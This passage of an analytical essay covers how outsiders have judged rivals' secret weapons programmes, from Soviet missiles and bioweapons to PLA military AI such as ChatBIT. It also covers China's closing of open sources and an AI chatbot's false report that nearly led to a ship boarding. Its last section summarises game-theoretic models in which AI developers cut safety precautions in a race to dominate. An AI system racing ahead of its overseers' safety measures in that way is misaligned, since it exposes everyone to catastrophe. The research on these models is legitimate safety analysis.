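The Chinese missile test that Morris says surprised American intelligence took place in summer 2021, and the Financial Times reported it that October. A rocket carried a nuclear-capable glide vehicle into space, and the vehicle circled the globe before descending towards its target. Such a weapon can approach from unexpected directions and leave little time for warning. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American military officer, said the test was very close to a "Sputnik moment". China's foreign ministry said it had tested a reusable spacecraft.

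American officials could at least follow the flight, but outsiders had only a small clue. The Chinese organisation that builds the Long March 2C rocket had announced the rocket's 77th and 79th flights and said nothing about a 78th. Some observers of China's space programme guessed that there had been a secret launch, but they could not have guessed what it carried.

The silos and the glide vehicle appeared in the same year, under the same secretive government. A silo field is visible for months during construction, whereas a flight lasts only a couple of hours and the work before it happens indoors. Officials with satellites and spies had much better evidence about the test than the public did, but most of it came from the test itself.

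### Biological weapons in civilian laboratories

In the 1970s the Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons and, at about the same time, began to expand its programme for making them. Much of the new work took place in institutes and factories under Biopreparat, an organisation that officially belonged to the civilian biotechnology industry. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

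American officials suspected the Soviets of breaking the treaty and publicly accused them of it, but they badly underestimated the programme's size and did not understand Biopreparat's part in it. Satellites could photograph the institutes, but a fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and the staff of some institutes also did real civilian research. Some Americans probably also doubted that the Soviets would spend heavily on weapons that the United States had given up in 1969 as having little military use.

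The best physical clue came from an accident. In April 1979 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began dying of anthrax, and Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American intelligence suspected a leak from a military laboratory. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the US government, and some other scientists thought the Soviet explanation was plausible. The only evidence available was émigrés' stories and Soviet medical reports, which were not enough to settle the question.

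After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team to Sverdlovsk, where anthrax had killed at least 66 people. The team interviewed families and plotted where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running downwind from the military compound. Farm animals had also died further along the same line. In 1994 the team concluded that the spores had come from the compound, so Meselson's own research disproved the account he had once found plausible.

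The laboratory at Sverdlovsk was military, so even a correct assessment of it revealed little about the civilian institutes. Britain and the United States learned about those mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of them, who defected in 1989. When British and American experts toured several sites in January 1991, their hosts said the equipment was for vaccine research and defence. The experts were unconvinced, but they had the advantage of being inside the right buildings and knowing from Pasechnik what to ask about. An analyst with only overhead photographs could have done little better than guess.

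### What Soviet officers believed about nuclear war

In the 1970s many Western readers noticed how much Soviet military writing dealt with fighting and winning a nuclear war. The historian Richard Pipes concluded that Soviet leaders believed the better-prepared country could win such a war and survive as a working society, and that they did not think it would be mutual suicide.

According to the Max Planck Digital Library, the most important Soviet military journal, *Military Thought*, was marked on its covers for generals, admirals and officers only and remained classified until 1989. In 1960 the Soviets added a top secret edition in which senior officers could argue more freely. Penkovsky began passing articles from it to the West in 1961.

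According to Bird and Bird in *CIA Analysis of the Warsaw Pact Forces*, the articles revealed that one group of generals wanted to conquer Europe with massive nuclear strikes and give ground forces only a small role, while more traditional officers wanted to keep large armoured forces. The dispute also appeared in open publications after a speech by Khrushchev in January 1960, so a careful reader could have known about it. The secret edition gave the arguments in full and showed which senior officers were making them.

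American analysts used the articles, which Soviet generals had written for each other, in an estimate of November 1961. They concluded that Soviet leaders did not want a general war and did not expect the West to attack. Soviet officials had said publicly that any local war with the West would inevitably become a general one, but the analysts judged that this was not necessarily Soviet policy. The articles helped them understand Soviet thinking better than the public statements did, but did not show how many missiles the government would buy. The same analysts expected the Soviets to have "several hundred" ICBMs between 1964 and 1967. The actual number was nearly 700 by mid-1967 and rising fast.

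Secret articles could also reach readers very late. The CIA's *Military Thought (USSR): Certain Questions of Soviet Military Art* (1977) is a translation of an article that appeared 14 years earlier, in the first secret issue of 1963.

After the Cold War, the Pentagon paid a contractor, BDM, to ask former Soviet officials what they had thought during it. John Hines, who led the work, had spent about nine years among American government analysts. He interviewed Soviet officers, military analysts and arms industry managers. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995), his thesis version of the study, concludes that most American observers understood the basic principles of Soviet nuclear doctrine but in some cases seriously misjudged Soviet intentions.

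The interviews contradict Pipes on the main point. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that a 1968 Soviet defence ministry study found that Moscow could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. One general remembered that during a 1972 exercise Brezhnev trembled when his staff asked him to press a launch button, and wanted to know whether it was definitely only an exercise. Soviet writers kept discussing victory partly because the official ideology required it.

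Those who took a calmer view of the Soviets were also wrong about some things. For years, Soviet leaders kept open the option of striking first if they believed an American attack was coming, though American officials came to think they were unlikely to do so. In a crisis, an American president who trusted this reassuring view might have alarmed Moscow without realising how dangerous that was.

Hines also asked why the Soviets had built so many missiles, and found that their nuclear build-up was "relatively unresponsive" to American actions. Arms manufacturers were influential enough to deliver more weapons than the forces had asked for, and design bureaus competed to produce different missiles for the same job. Yet the former officials also said they had wanted more ICBMs because they believed the United States was trying to stay ahead. Both accounts could be true if fear of the United States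 justified the programme and the factories largely determined its size. If so, the Soviets had the motives of an arms race, but an outsider comparing the two sides' yearly totals might have found little sign of one.

The interviews did not settle whether industry had set the numbers, even though the officials had worked inside the system and spoke freely after it ended. They were recalling events from up to 30 years before, and some of the officers disliked the industrialists they blamed. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not fully persuaded that industry was responsible.

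The missile-gap forecasters had not yet photographed most of the Soviet Union, but better access did not reliably make later American analysts more careful. Hines writes that much of the evidence, including the most secret, was "profoundly ambiguous", and that analysts on both sides of the debate were reluctant to admit it. In 1976 the CIA gave Team B, a group of outside critics led by Pipes, the same secret data as its own staff. Team B forecast that the Soviets would have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but they had 235. It also found no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, and treated this as a worrying sign that the Soviets might have hidden one.

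### A chatbot built on Llama

The full truth has not come out in any comparable case involving AI. The closest example is a published claim that outsiders can compare with its source. On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the PLA had built a military tool from Llama, a family of AI models that the American company Meta lets anyone download. Reuters relied on a June 2024 paper by six authors at three Chinese institutions, two of which belong to the PLA's Academy of Military Science.

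The researchers had built ChatBIT by further training a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. It answered questions on military subjects, and they reported that it did better than some other models of similar size, but they did not fully explain how they measured this. They hoped a later version could help with training, planning and commanders' decisions.

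The paper is good evidence that researchers at a leading PLA institution could adapt an American model and wanted to. It does not show that any unit used ChatBIT. Reuters made this clear, but some later headlines said China's military was already using Meta's AI. The paper also describes nothing like Larkspur, which would have to recognise guns in live video.

Meta dismissed the work, saying that the model was old and that 100,000 records were a tiny amount of data. The model's age was a fair point, since Meta had released much larger models by then. The objection about data is weaker, because developers often need only a small set of examples to adapt a model already trained on trillions of words. Meta also had a reason to play the story down, because its licence prohibited military use and critics were blaming it for giving its models away.

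The larger collection of Chinese papers that Reuters and Cheung examined in 2026 suggests that ChatBIT was an early example of a common practice. The headlines about ChatBIT will have been right by luck if the PLA gave a better version to thousands of officers, but a defector or an archive may one day reveal that it never left the laboratory, which would mean that the paper was accurate and the headlines were wrong.

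### Objects, laboratories and intentions

Outsiders have done best with large, fixed objects that take a long time to build and have an obvious purpose. Once satellites covered enough of the Soviet Union, analysts could count its missile launchers, and 60 years later a few people with commercial images could find China's silos. Outsiders have done worse when they used a visible object to estimate what was hidden inside it, as Karber did with the tunnels.

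Outside analysts did badly with laboratories whose equipment also had civilian uses, and learned most when somebody left the programme and talked. They also misjudged intentions, even with access to stolen documents. They expected too many Soviet ICBMs in 1960 and too few in 1964, and each time they had filled gaps in the evidence with an assumption about what Soviet leaders wanted.

These cases are a biased sample. People remember the missile gap because the error was enormous and affected an American election, while estimates that were roughly right get less attention. The Soviet cases are also unusually well documented because the state collapsed and its officials talked. Programmes that have stayed secret are missing from the sample, so nobody can use it to work out how often outsiders miss something. Garthoff's list of more routine errors from the 1950s partly offsets the bias towards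 famous ones. American agencies overestimated Soviet submarines, aircraft carriers and fighters, and underestimated medium bombers, uranium production and the growth of military spending. He thinks none of those errors had an important influence on policy.

Data centres are the part of AI most comparable to missile launchers. Military software is closer to the biological weapons programme, because both use the same equipment as civilian work. Outsiders have some advantages they lacked with Biopreparat, though. AI researchers, including some serving in the military, publish a great deal, and anyone can download an open model such as Llama and test what it can do before an army adapts it.

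An accident with AI would probably be harder to trace than the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk. Anthrax is rare, and the wind had carried it along a line that investigators could still map 13 years later. If Larkspur mistook a school bus for a gun, the wreck would hold no similar clue that AI was involved.

Forecasts would also be harder. The analysts of September 1961 correctly predicted the Soviet force of mid-1963 because the Soviets needed about 18 months to finish a launch complex, so most of that force was already under construction. Copying Larkspur takes far less time, so even an accurate count of the brigades using it in June would be a poor guide to the number in December.

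## Whether open sources are closing faster than methods improve

The researchers who found China's missile silos in 2021 used commercial satellite images, which Beijing could not delete. Chinese officials have much more control over written sources, and since 2022 they have closed many of them to foreigners. The United States has also cut back its public work on Chinese military texts. Over the same period, analysts have gained language models that can search far more Chinese writing than any team could read, so it isn't obvious whether outsiders now know more or less.

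### Databases, journals and newspapers

In September 2022 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, began enforcing rules that require a review of major data exports. In April 2023 CNKI, the academic database that Bresnick searched for Chinese views on military AI, cut foreign users off from part of its collection. According to The China Project's *Cut off from China’s data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty*, users abroad lost access to master's and doctoral theses, conference proceedings, statistical yearbooks and the national census. CNKI had 1,600 institutional users outside mainland China.

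Journal articles are not on that list, and a researcher at Leiden University said he could still use the sections he needed most. For military AI, the theses are probably the most serious loss, because students usually explain the algorithms they build in more detail than an official would.

Foreigners lost access to Chinese company databases at about the same time. Qichacha began asking users for a Chinese phone number, which is hard to get without a Chinese identity card. Tianyancha stopped loading for visitors without a mainland Chinese IP address. Analysts need databases like these to find out who owns a firm that has won a PLA contract.

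On 8 February 2025 the regulator released measures on online military information. Morris writes that they ban producing, copying or spreading military secrets, defence industry secrets and other undisclosed information, and that they apply to individual social media users as well as firms that run military websites. According to a CNN report he cites, the forbidden subjects include weapons tests, exercises, deployments and the organisation of units, unless the PLA has already disclosed them.

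These measures threaten one of the better remaining sources, Chinese social media users who follow the PLA. Morris thinks they provide some of the best up-to-date analysis of its new equipment. He sees early signs that people are sharing less, but he gives no count of closed accounts and says the effects are not yet clear.

The PLA has also withdrawn some of its publications. *China Military Science*, one of its two most authoritative journals, no longer appears to be publicly available. Several years ago the PLA removed access to its air force and navy newspapers, which had given details about those services that are hard to find elsewhere. The public can still read *PLA Daily*, follow the defence ministry's press conferences, and see the social media accounts where regional commands post news of their exercises.

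### A test of 13,508 government websites

Most evidence of closure consists of examples like these, but Brussee (2026), in *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*, tried to measure how far Chinese officials now keep foreigners away from Chinese websites. This is the reverse of China's "Great Firewall", which stops people in China from reaching parts of the foreign internet.

In November 2025 he tried to load all 13,508 addresses in the official register of government websites from 14 places, including Los Angeles, Lagos, Tokyo and Shanghai. The register covers ministries, provinces, cities and counties. He used residential connections so that his requests would look as if they came from an ordinary person at home and not a data centre. He gave each site three attempts of 15 seconds, each through a different connection.

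Shanghai served as the control, because a site that failed there as well was probably broken or had detected the automated testing. From Shanghai, 91.3 percent of the sites loaded normally, compared with 66.4 percent from Hong Kong and 64.9 percent from Taiwan. From every other test location, fewer than half did, ranging from 46.7 percent in the Netherlands to 49.7 percent in South Africa.

An unreachable site is not necessarily a blocked one, so Brussee sorted the failures by the point at which each request stopped.

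| Type of failure | How Brussee identified it | Share of sites |
|---|---|---|
| Address lookup blocked | Only lookup servers outside China fail to find the site | 2–3% |
| Foreign traffic diverted | The network sends foreign visitors to a machine that does not serve the page | Under 1% |
| Time-out | No answer within 15 seconds | 38–40% |
| Server refusal | The site's own server returns the standard code for "forbidden" | 5–7% |

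He checked dozens of the lookup failures by hand, and all were deliberate. He found a diversion in the city of Shaoyang, whose websites worked in mainland China and Hong Kong but returned an error elsewhere. He got the same error when he forced a request through to the network's machines inside China, which suggests a rule against foreign visitors rather than a faulty machine abroad.

The time-outs are by far the largest group, and Brussee thinks most come from poor connections. He traced one request from the Netherlands to a provincial department in Shaanxi. It reached China quickly, then bounced between cities and never arrived. Time-outs were common in some inland prefectures and rare around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, where the main international links are. Xinjiang and Tibet did not have many, although officials there have the most to hide from foreigners. He can't rule out that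 the Great Firewall's inspection of traffic adds to the delays.

For the American connections, Brussee counted 1,125 sites, or 8.3 percent, that openly blocked foreigners. Some of the sites that timed out may also do so, because the requests never got far enough to receive a refusal. To allow for this, he applied the 5.6 percent rate of server refusals to the 39 percent of sites that had timed out:

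1,125 + (0.056 × 0.39 × 13,508) ≈ 1,420

That is 10.5 percent of the total. It is probably a little low, because the 5.6 percent is a share of all sites, including those whose servers never received a request. Nearly 10 percent of the sites whose servers received one refused it. If the timed-out sites refuse foreigners at that rate, the count is about 1,630 sites, or 12 percent.

Either way, headlines saying that China blocks half its government websites would be wrong. But a foreign researcher still can't read a page that fails to load because of a bad connection.

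### Why local officials block foreigners

Brussee found no central order to block foreign visitors and attributes the pattern to pressures on local officials. Beijing uses "cybersecurity" broadly, to include the risk that foreigners will combine harmless public facts into something secret, which is also the worry behind the American compilation rule. In 2018 an article on the website of China's state secrets administration warned about foreign open-source intelligence and named Bellingcat, a group of online investigators. In 2022 the State Council, the country's cabinet, told officials to prevent leaks caused by combining published data.

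Since 2019 the central government has inspected official websites every year, and the results affect officials' careers. A website fails automatically if it leaks state secrets or causes a serious public outcry. Inspectors also check that it loads quickly, but they don't test it from abroad. An official can therefore reduce one risk to his career by blocking all foreign visitors, without creating another.

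The blocking is patchy, which fits this explanation. Anhui province has consistently blocked foreigners since October 2022, and Henan also blocks them on a large scale, but most provinces have only scattered cases. The national legislature blocked its site for only three days, in May 2024. One site in Zhejiang showed foreign visitors a message saying their address had been blocked after a suspected attack, even when that address had never connected to the site before.

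Brussee acknowledges that this evidence is circumstantial. Some officials may mainly want to stop attacks that flood a site with traffic, many of which come from abroad. He also has no comparable earlier data. A 2024 report he co-wrote found about 26 percent of a small, unsystematic sample of government sites unreachable, so the two figures do not show that the problem has doubled.

He also didn't test the PLA's own sites. His study is indirectly relevant to military AI because local governments publish much of what an outsider would want to know about a new data centre or a supplier's factory. American government and military websites have also blocked visitors from mainland China and Hong Kong.

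### American translations and the China Aerospace Studies Institute

The Foreign Broadcast Information Service, which monitored broadcasts for the American government, also translated foreign newspapers and journals. The public could subscribe to many of these translations until the end of 2013, when the CIA stopped supplying them. Officials still have access through the service's successor, the Open Source Enterprise. Morris wants the government to reopen the translations to the public, perhaps through the Library of Congress. He adds that RAND and the Center for Naval Analyses, which research the PLA for the government, increasingly keep their reports from the public.

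The US Air Force has produced some of the best public translations since then. Its China Aerospace Studies Institute translated both recent editions of *Science of Military Strategy* and the 2006 *Science of Campaigns* into English, and in March 2026 it added the 2004 textbook on missile campaigns. According to *China is Watching Us. Is the U.S. Air Force Still Watching China?* (Mattis and Nye, 2026), the institute did this work with ten civilian staff, and visitors to its website downloaded more than 50,000 reports in 2025.

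In September 2026 Air University, the institute's parent body, moved to eliminate all ten posts. The Air Force said that the institute's "mission continues" under "assigned military service members". *Air Force, civilian staff dispute status of China Aerospace Studies Institute* (Scanlon, 2026) reported that the director, Brendan Mulvaney, disagreed. He said that civilians had always done all of the research and that the decision would effectively end the institute. A notice on the institute's website, later removed, said that Air University "has decided to close" it.

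Both accounts can be literally true, because an office can keep its name and mission without anyone able to do the work. According to Mattis and Nye, the military posts are two master sergeants and a deputy's job that has been vacant for over a year. Mulvaney is defending his own staff, and Mattis runs the Jamestown Foundation, which publishes similar research, so none of the critics is neutral. But the Air Force has not explained how two sergeants would replace ten specialists, and the critics are more convincing on whether the office can still do its work.

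Mulvaney also said the cut had nothing to do with the institute's mission. Air University exists to teach officers, and the institute has no students of its own. If he is right, the public is losing these translations because of a staffing decision, not because anyone wanted to keep them secret.

The decision was still in dispute in November. On 4 November, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat on the House committee on China asked the Air Force for a briefing (Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar, Khanna Seek Answers on Air Force Changes*, 2026). They warned that the service might have to pay outside contractors for the same knowledge. Five days later, Secretary Hegseth ordered a wider overhaul of the military colleges that includes cutting civilians (Fletcher, *Hegseth to cut civilians from military service colleges, wants focus on 'victory'*, 2026). The order could also affect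 the China centres at the Army, Navy and Marine Corps colleges. By early December, the Air Force seems to have given no public sign that it had changed its mind.

### Publishing a finding and losing its source

Suppose an analyst finds a spare-parts notice that shows which brigade has received Larkspur. If she publishes its web address, colleagues can check her reading, but the ministry can also find the notice and delete it. The notice may stay online if she withholds the address, but then her readers have to trust her.

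In May 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that American think-tank studies had alarmed Beijing and had helped prompt the new limits on databases. CSET acknowledged that the newspaper had named it for using CNKI and other open sources. The studies were plausibly one cause among several. The rules on data exports came first, the regulator cited cybersecurity reviews when it restricted CNKI, and Chinese officials had worried about foreign open-source intelligence for years.

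CSET called the loss of access dismaying and said it would carry on. But its 2026 study, unlike the one from 2021, did not give readers the means to check its documents.

Mark Witzke, an analyst at the research firm Rhodium Group, told The China Project that researchers shouldn't hold back, because somebody will eventually use any data that is open. A simple calculation supports his view. If 20 teams use the same database, and each has a 5 percent chance of provoking its closure in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. If one team withholds its findings, the chance falls only to 62 percent, so its sacrifice benefits almost no one.

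The argument is weaker where a small group has found a source that nobody else uses. It also leaves out the personal risk to researchers, especially those with relatives in China. China revised its anti-espionage law in 2023 to cover documents and data related to national security, without defining national security. Victor Shih of the University of California, San Diego, said that even using public information could now break the law.

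Researchers can reduce the problem by having a second team inspect the documents privately and report whether they support the findings, or by archiving the originals and releasing them later. Archived copies can also show what a government wants to hide. In 2022 the UN human rights office drew on Chinese government websites for a report on Xinjiang, and the authorities took down several of the sources and later reposted them without the sensitive parts. Anyone who had saved the earlier versions could see what had been removed.

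### What governments still have to publish

Closing sources also creates problems for governments. Chinese companies need to know which rules apply to them, and Beijing relies on published information to catch corrupt local officials. Brussee thinks this is one reason government websites block foreign addresses instead of requiring a Chinese phone number, as Qichacha does, since a phone check would also keep out some Chinese citizens. Blocking foreign addresses still shuts out foreign investors and Chinese people living abroad. Jiangxi province blocked foreigners from all its provincial-level sites in early 2025 but had stopped by November, though five of its cities were still blocking them.

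The PLA has more reason to keep some sources open than others. It still needs public tenders to reach new suppliers, though it can take a notice down once it has chosen a supplier. It has no similar reason to publish doctrine, because it can give officers textbooks and journals through its own schools and networks. Outsiders will therefore probably keep seeing more of what the PLA buys than of how it plans to fight.

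Researchers can still get around many of the barriers. Some buy files from sellers on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, and some use software that gives them a Chinese internet address. Getting such an address has become harder because China's campaign against unlicensed services has left most established providers without servers in the mainland. The remaining services are mostly for Chinese people abroad who want to watch Chinese films, and they may not be secure.

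Archives preserve what has already appeared. Brussee used the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, to work out when Anhui began its blocking, and CSET still has its copies of the PLA's requests. But archives on a subject like AI get less useful every year, because the requests from 2023 and 2024 will soon describe software that the PLA has replaced.

Scholars have studied a closed China before. Erickson, in *Studying a Closing China*, recommends a 2024 collection of lectures on the methods that specialists used in the 1960s and 1970s, when hardly any of them could visit. They compared official texts closely and noticed small changes in wording and in who appeared beside whom. Analysts could use such methods to detect that Chinese leaders had changed their minds about autonomous weapons, but the methods would be little help in finding out whether a weapon worked.

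### Reading more with AI

For years analysts had more Chinese text than they could read, and language models can translate and sort it cheaply. Older AI tools helped too. Fortune (2024) describes a company that, well before the boom in generative AI, used AI to analyze unclassified data about Chinese fentanyl trafficking and found far more in it than people working alone.

An example with invented numbers shows how a model should help and where it can mislead. An analyst has 100,000 procurement notices, 100 of which concern targeting software. Her model flags 95 of those 100, but it also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 99,900, which is 999 notices. She now has 1,094 notices to read instead of 100,000, but only 95 of them, or about 9 percent, concern targeting. She can produce a good study by reading them all, but if she lets the model count them and write the summary, she may report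 more than ten times as many targeting projects as there are.

The same tools are available to everyone. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had stopped an Iran-linked user who was using its Claude models to build software to track US naval forces from public information, including transponder signals and commercial satellite images. During the war with Iran, Chinese companies used AI on satellite and open data to reveal American troop and equipment movements, according to the OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Expose U.S. Military Movements During Iran Conflict* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press reports. In response, American officials asked for the distribution of satellite images to stop.

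Better methods can cause sources to close, because officials have more reason to hide mundane facts when software can combine thousands of them. The State Council's 2022 instruction and the American request on satellite images are both reactions to this.

Whether access is shrinking faster than methods are improving seems to depend on the type of source, and no single number measures it. For Chinese doctrine, access is shrinking faster, because a model can't summarise the 2020 guidelines on joint operations if the PLA never releases them. For procurement, where the main difficulty used to be the volume of documents, better tools have probably helped more than reduced access has hurt, at least while the PLA keeps posting tenders.

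### The false report about a Chinese ship

An incident from the war with Iran shows what can happen when nobody checks an AI system's conclusion. In the spring of 2026 the American military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report said it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false. CNN broke the story on 18 September, citing four anonymous sources, and Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, gives the sequence of events:

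1. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest.
2. The chatbot combined open-source information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which then circulated within the military.
4. Aircraft took off, and armed personnel got ready to board.
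5. Officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the mistake and called off the operation.

One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", but the source was guessing how China would have reacted to a boarding. The Pentagon has not confirmed the story. A defence official told Ornedo (2026, *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*) that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, and it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

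A single failure does not show how often such tools are wrong, and human analysts have made worse mistakes without AI, such as the American forecast of 500 Soviet missiles. Here AI made it easier for a weak conclusion to look like a strong one. A hurried note from one analyst would probably have prompted questions, but this conclusion arrived in the usual format of a finished report. CNN's sources also said that different parts of the military use different AI tools, with no common standard for verifying the output.

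The chatbot had access to intercepted signals that no outsider could get, and its answer was still wrong. The officials caught the error because they could check the original intelligence. Outsiders who rely on AI summaries of Chinese documents also need access to the originals, which gets harder each time a website closes or a research team withholds its sources.

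## Whether secrecy makes rivals race harder

Unlike the officials who checked the report on the Chinese ship, a government deciding how many weapons to buy can rarely see the original documents, because its rival holds them. Many scholars think governments in this position arm more than they need to. Mathematical models of technology races give more mixed results, and Chinese writing about the American military suggests that public displays can alarm a rival at least as much as secrets do.

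### Preparing for the worse case

The usual argument draws on two American political scientists. In the 1970s Robert Jervis explained how the security dilemma can trap states that only want to be safe, and argued that leaders often read too much hostility into a rival's build-up. In 1995 James Fearon argued that states may fight a war neither wants because each has private information about its own strength and resolve, and a reason to misstate it. His reasoning also applies to buying weapons.

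Suppose Larkspur's owner thinks the neighbour has between 20 and 60 targeting systems, with every number equally likely. The owner wants to match the neighbour, and expects each missing system to cost it three times as much as each surplus one. It should keep buying until there is only a one-in-four chance that it will need another:

20 + 0.75 × (60 − 20) = 50

The owner's average estimate is 40, so uncertainty has added ten systems to the order. If the owner could narrow the range to 35 to 45, it would buy only 42 or 43. The neighbour could announce that it has 20, but a neighbour with 60 might well announce the same, so the owner has little reason to believe it.

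The result depends on a shortage being worse than a surplus. If a surplus were three times as bad as a shortage, perhaps because the money would otherwise buy shells, the same uncertainty would lead the owner to buy only 30. Secrecy should therefore increase purchases most where a shortage could be fatal, as with the forces that protect a nuclear deterrent. The effect is much less certain for software that helps with planning or supply.

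States could reduce the uncertainty by revealing their strength, but they often gain from hiding it. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites an earlier model by Meirowitz and Sartori in which states keep their capabilities private to get better terms in negotiations, even though this makes war more likely.

### A model in which knowledge adds to the danger

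Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first very powerful AI. They concluded that teams could become more reckless by learning about their own and each other's capabilities. With two teams, the race works as follows:

1. Each team receives a capability, *c*, at random between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the higher score wins.
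3. The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster that is equally bad for both teams.
4. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if the rival's AI works. The number *e* measures enmity. When it is 1, a team considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A team can add at most one point to its score by dropping its precautions, so a high *μ* means skill matters more than cutting corners.

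The paper then works out the Nash equilibrium, in which neither team could do better by changing only its own safety level. The answer depends on what the teams know, though *s* can never exceed 1:

- If neither team knows any capability, including its own, both choose *s* = *μ*/(2*e*).
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*), so weaker teams take more risks.
- If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger one chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead.

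Suppose two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) are racing, and the stronger has a capability of 1.2. If it knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.6 and has a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster if it wins. If it learns that its rival has a capability of 0.9, it knows the rival could score 0.9 by dropping all its precautions. The stronger team therefore lowers its safety level to 0.3 to avoid falling behind, and the chance of disaster rises to 70 percent. If it had learned that its rival's capability was 0.1, it could have taken every precaution and still won.

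Good and bad news partly cancel out over all the possible pairs of capabilities. The paper's formulas give these overall chances of disaster for two teams:

| What the teams know | *μ* = 1.5, *e* = 1 | *μ* = 1.5, *e* = 0.5 | *μ* = 4, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own | 50% | 33% | 8% |
| Both | 52% | 30% | 23% |

When *μ* is 1.5, most of the added danger comes from teams learning their own capability. Also learning the rival's capability makes little difference, and it slightly reduces the danger when enmity is moderate. When *μ* is 4, learning the rival's capability is much more harmful. Teams that know only their own capability take risks only if they are weak, so the winner will have taken risks only if both teams are weak, which is unlikely. Teams that know both capabilities take risks whenever the two capabilities are close, which happens more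 often.

### When disclosure helps and when it harms

In that model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager made the model more realistic by adding luck. If two states' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability

e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

Here *e* is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity. The race's decisiveness, *m*, measures how strongly a small lead determines the winner. A state that leads by 0.3 wins about 57 percent of the time if *m* is 1 and 95 percent if *m* is 10.

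Whether disclosure makes the race safer depends on decisiveness (*m*). In the paper's main example, where enmity is high, states that know each other's capabilities are safer than states that know only their own as long as *m* is below about 6. Above that, disclosure makes the race more dangerous. Disclosure helps when it reveals a wide gap, because the weaker state has less reason to take risks, or when luck matters so much that neither side gains much by cutting corners. It does harm when bitter rivals discover that they are nearly equal and expect a small lead to decide the outcome.

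Emery-Xu and colleagues offer four historical cases. They think Soviet secrecy about missiles, combined with Khrushchev's boasts, encouraged an American build-up that credible disclosure might have prevented. By contrast, the Soviet Union displayed its progress openly with Sputnik, and the United States responded by speeding up its own satellite programme. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without provoking a race. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear powers' lead is so well known that most other states do not try to catch up.

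The missile gap is weaker evidence than it seems that secrecy makes rivals race harder. The United States had about 40 intercontinental missiles when it learned in 1961 that the gap did not exist, and more than 1,000 by 1965. Some were probably already on order, but American leaders could have cancelled them and did not. To end the secrecy, Khrushchev would also have had to disclose that he had very few missiles, which he was trying to hide.

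The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, raises a similar problem, because uncertainty about a rival can start a programme that continues after the uncertainty has gone. Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But Emery-Xu and colleagues note Daniel Ellsberg's point that the project went on taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat had become apparent.

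### Keeping an agreement to slow down

Secrecy is more clearly harmful when rivals want to slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can each race, slow down or pause while safety research catches up. Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its progress for a time. Suppose both firms have agreed to work at half speed, and each sees the other's progress two years late. A firm that secretly worked at full speed could gain a lead equal to a year of full-speed work before its rival noticed.

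More openness does not always help, however. In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider firms that cannot resume development once they stop and may notice only later that a rival has stopped. If they notice too slowly, both may race until disaster. But if each firm has only moderate trust that its rival is rational, somewhat faster detection can make matters worse. Each becomes more willing to wait for proof that the other has stopped, because that proof would now come sooner, so neither stops first. Even faster detection restores the incentive to stop.

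Both papers are about firms, and their authors say only that the results might also apply to the United States and China.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind led them to make unsafe choices. This fits the prediction that weaker competitors take more risks, though the participants had far less to lose than a defence ministry does.

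### How well the models fit military AI

These models measure the chance of an accident, so they cannot directly show whether secrecy makes rivals build more. Armstrong and colleagues give each team a fixed capability, and Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the states in their model cannot change their budgets or stay out of the race. Secrecy could lead two real states to spend more while taking greater care.

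The trade-off between speed and safety fits military AI fairly well. Hegseth explicitly chose speed when he gave the instruction to treat slowness as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment." But some precautions also improve performance. If Larkspur's owner skips tests, the software may mistake more tractors for guns, which would endanger farmers and waste the army's shells.

The assumption of a single winner fits Larkspur poorly, because two neighbouring armies can both have targeting software and neither wins permanently by getting it first. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect little corner-cutting in a race for a better tank or fighter aircraft, because losing such a race does a state relatively little harm. Larkspur is more like a better tank. The assumption is more plausible for a race to build AI so capable that its first owner could dominate everyone else, if such dominance is possible.

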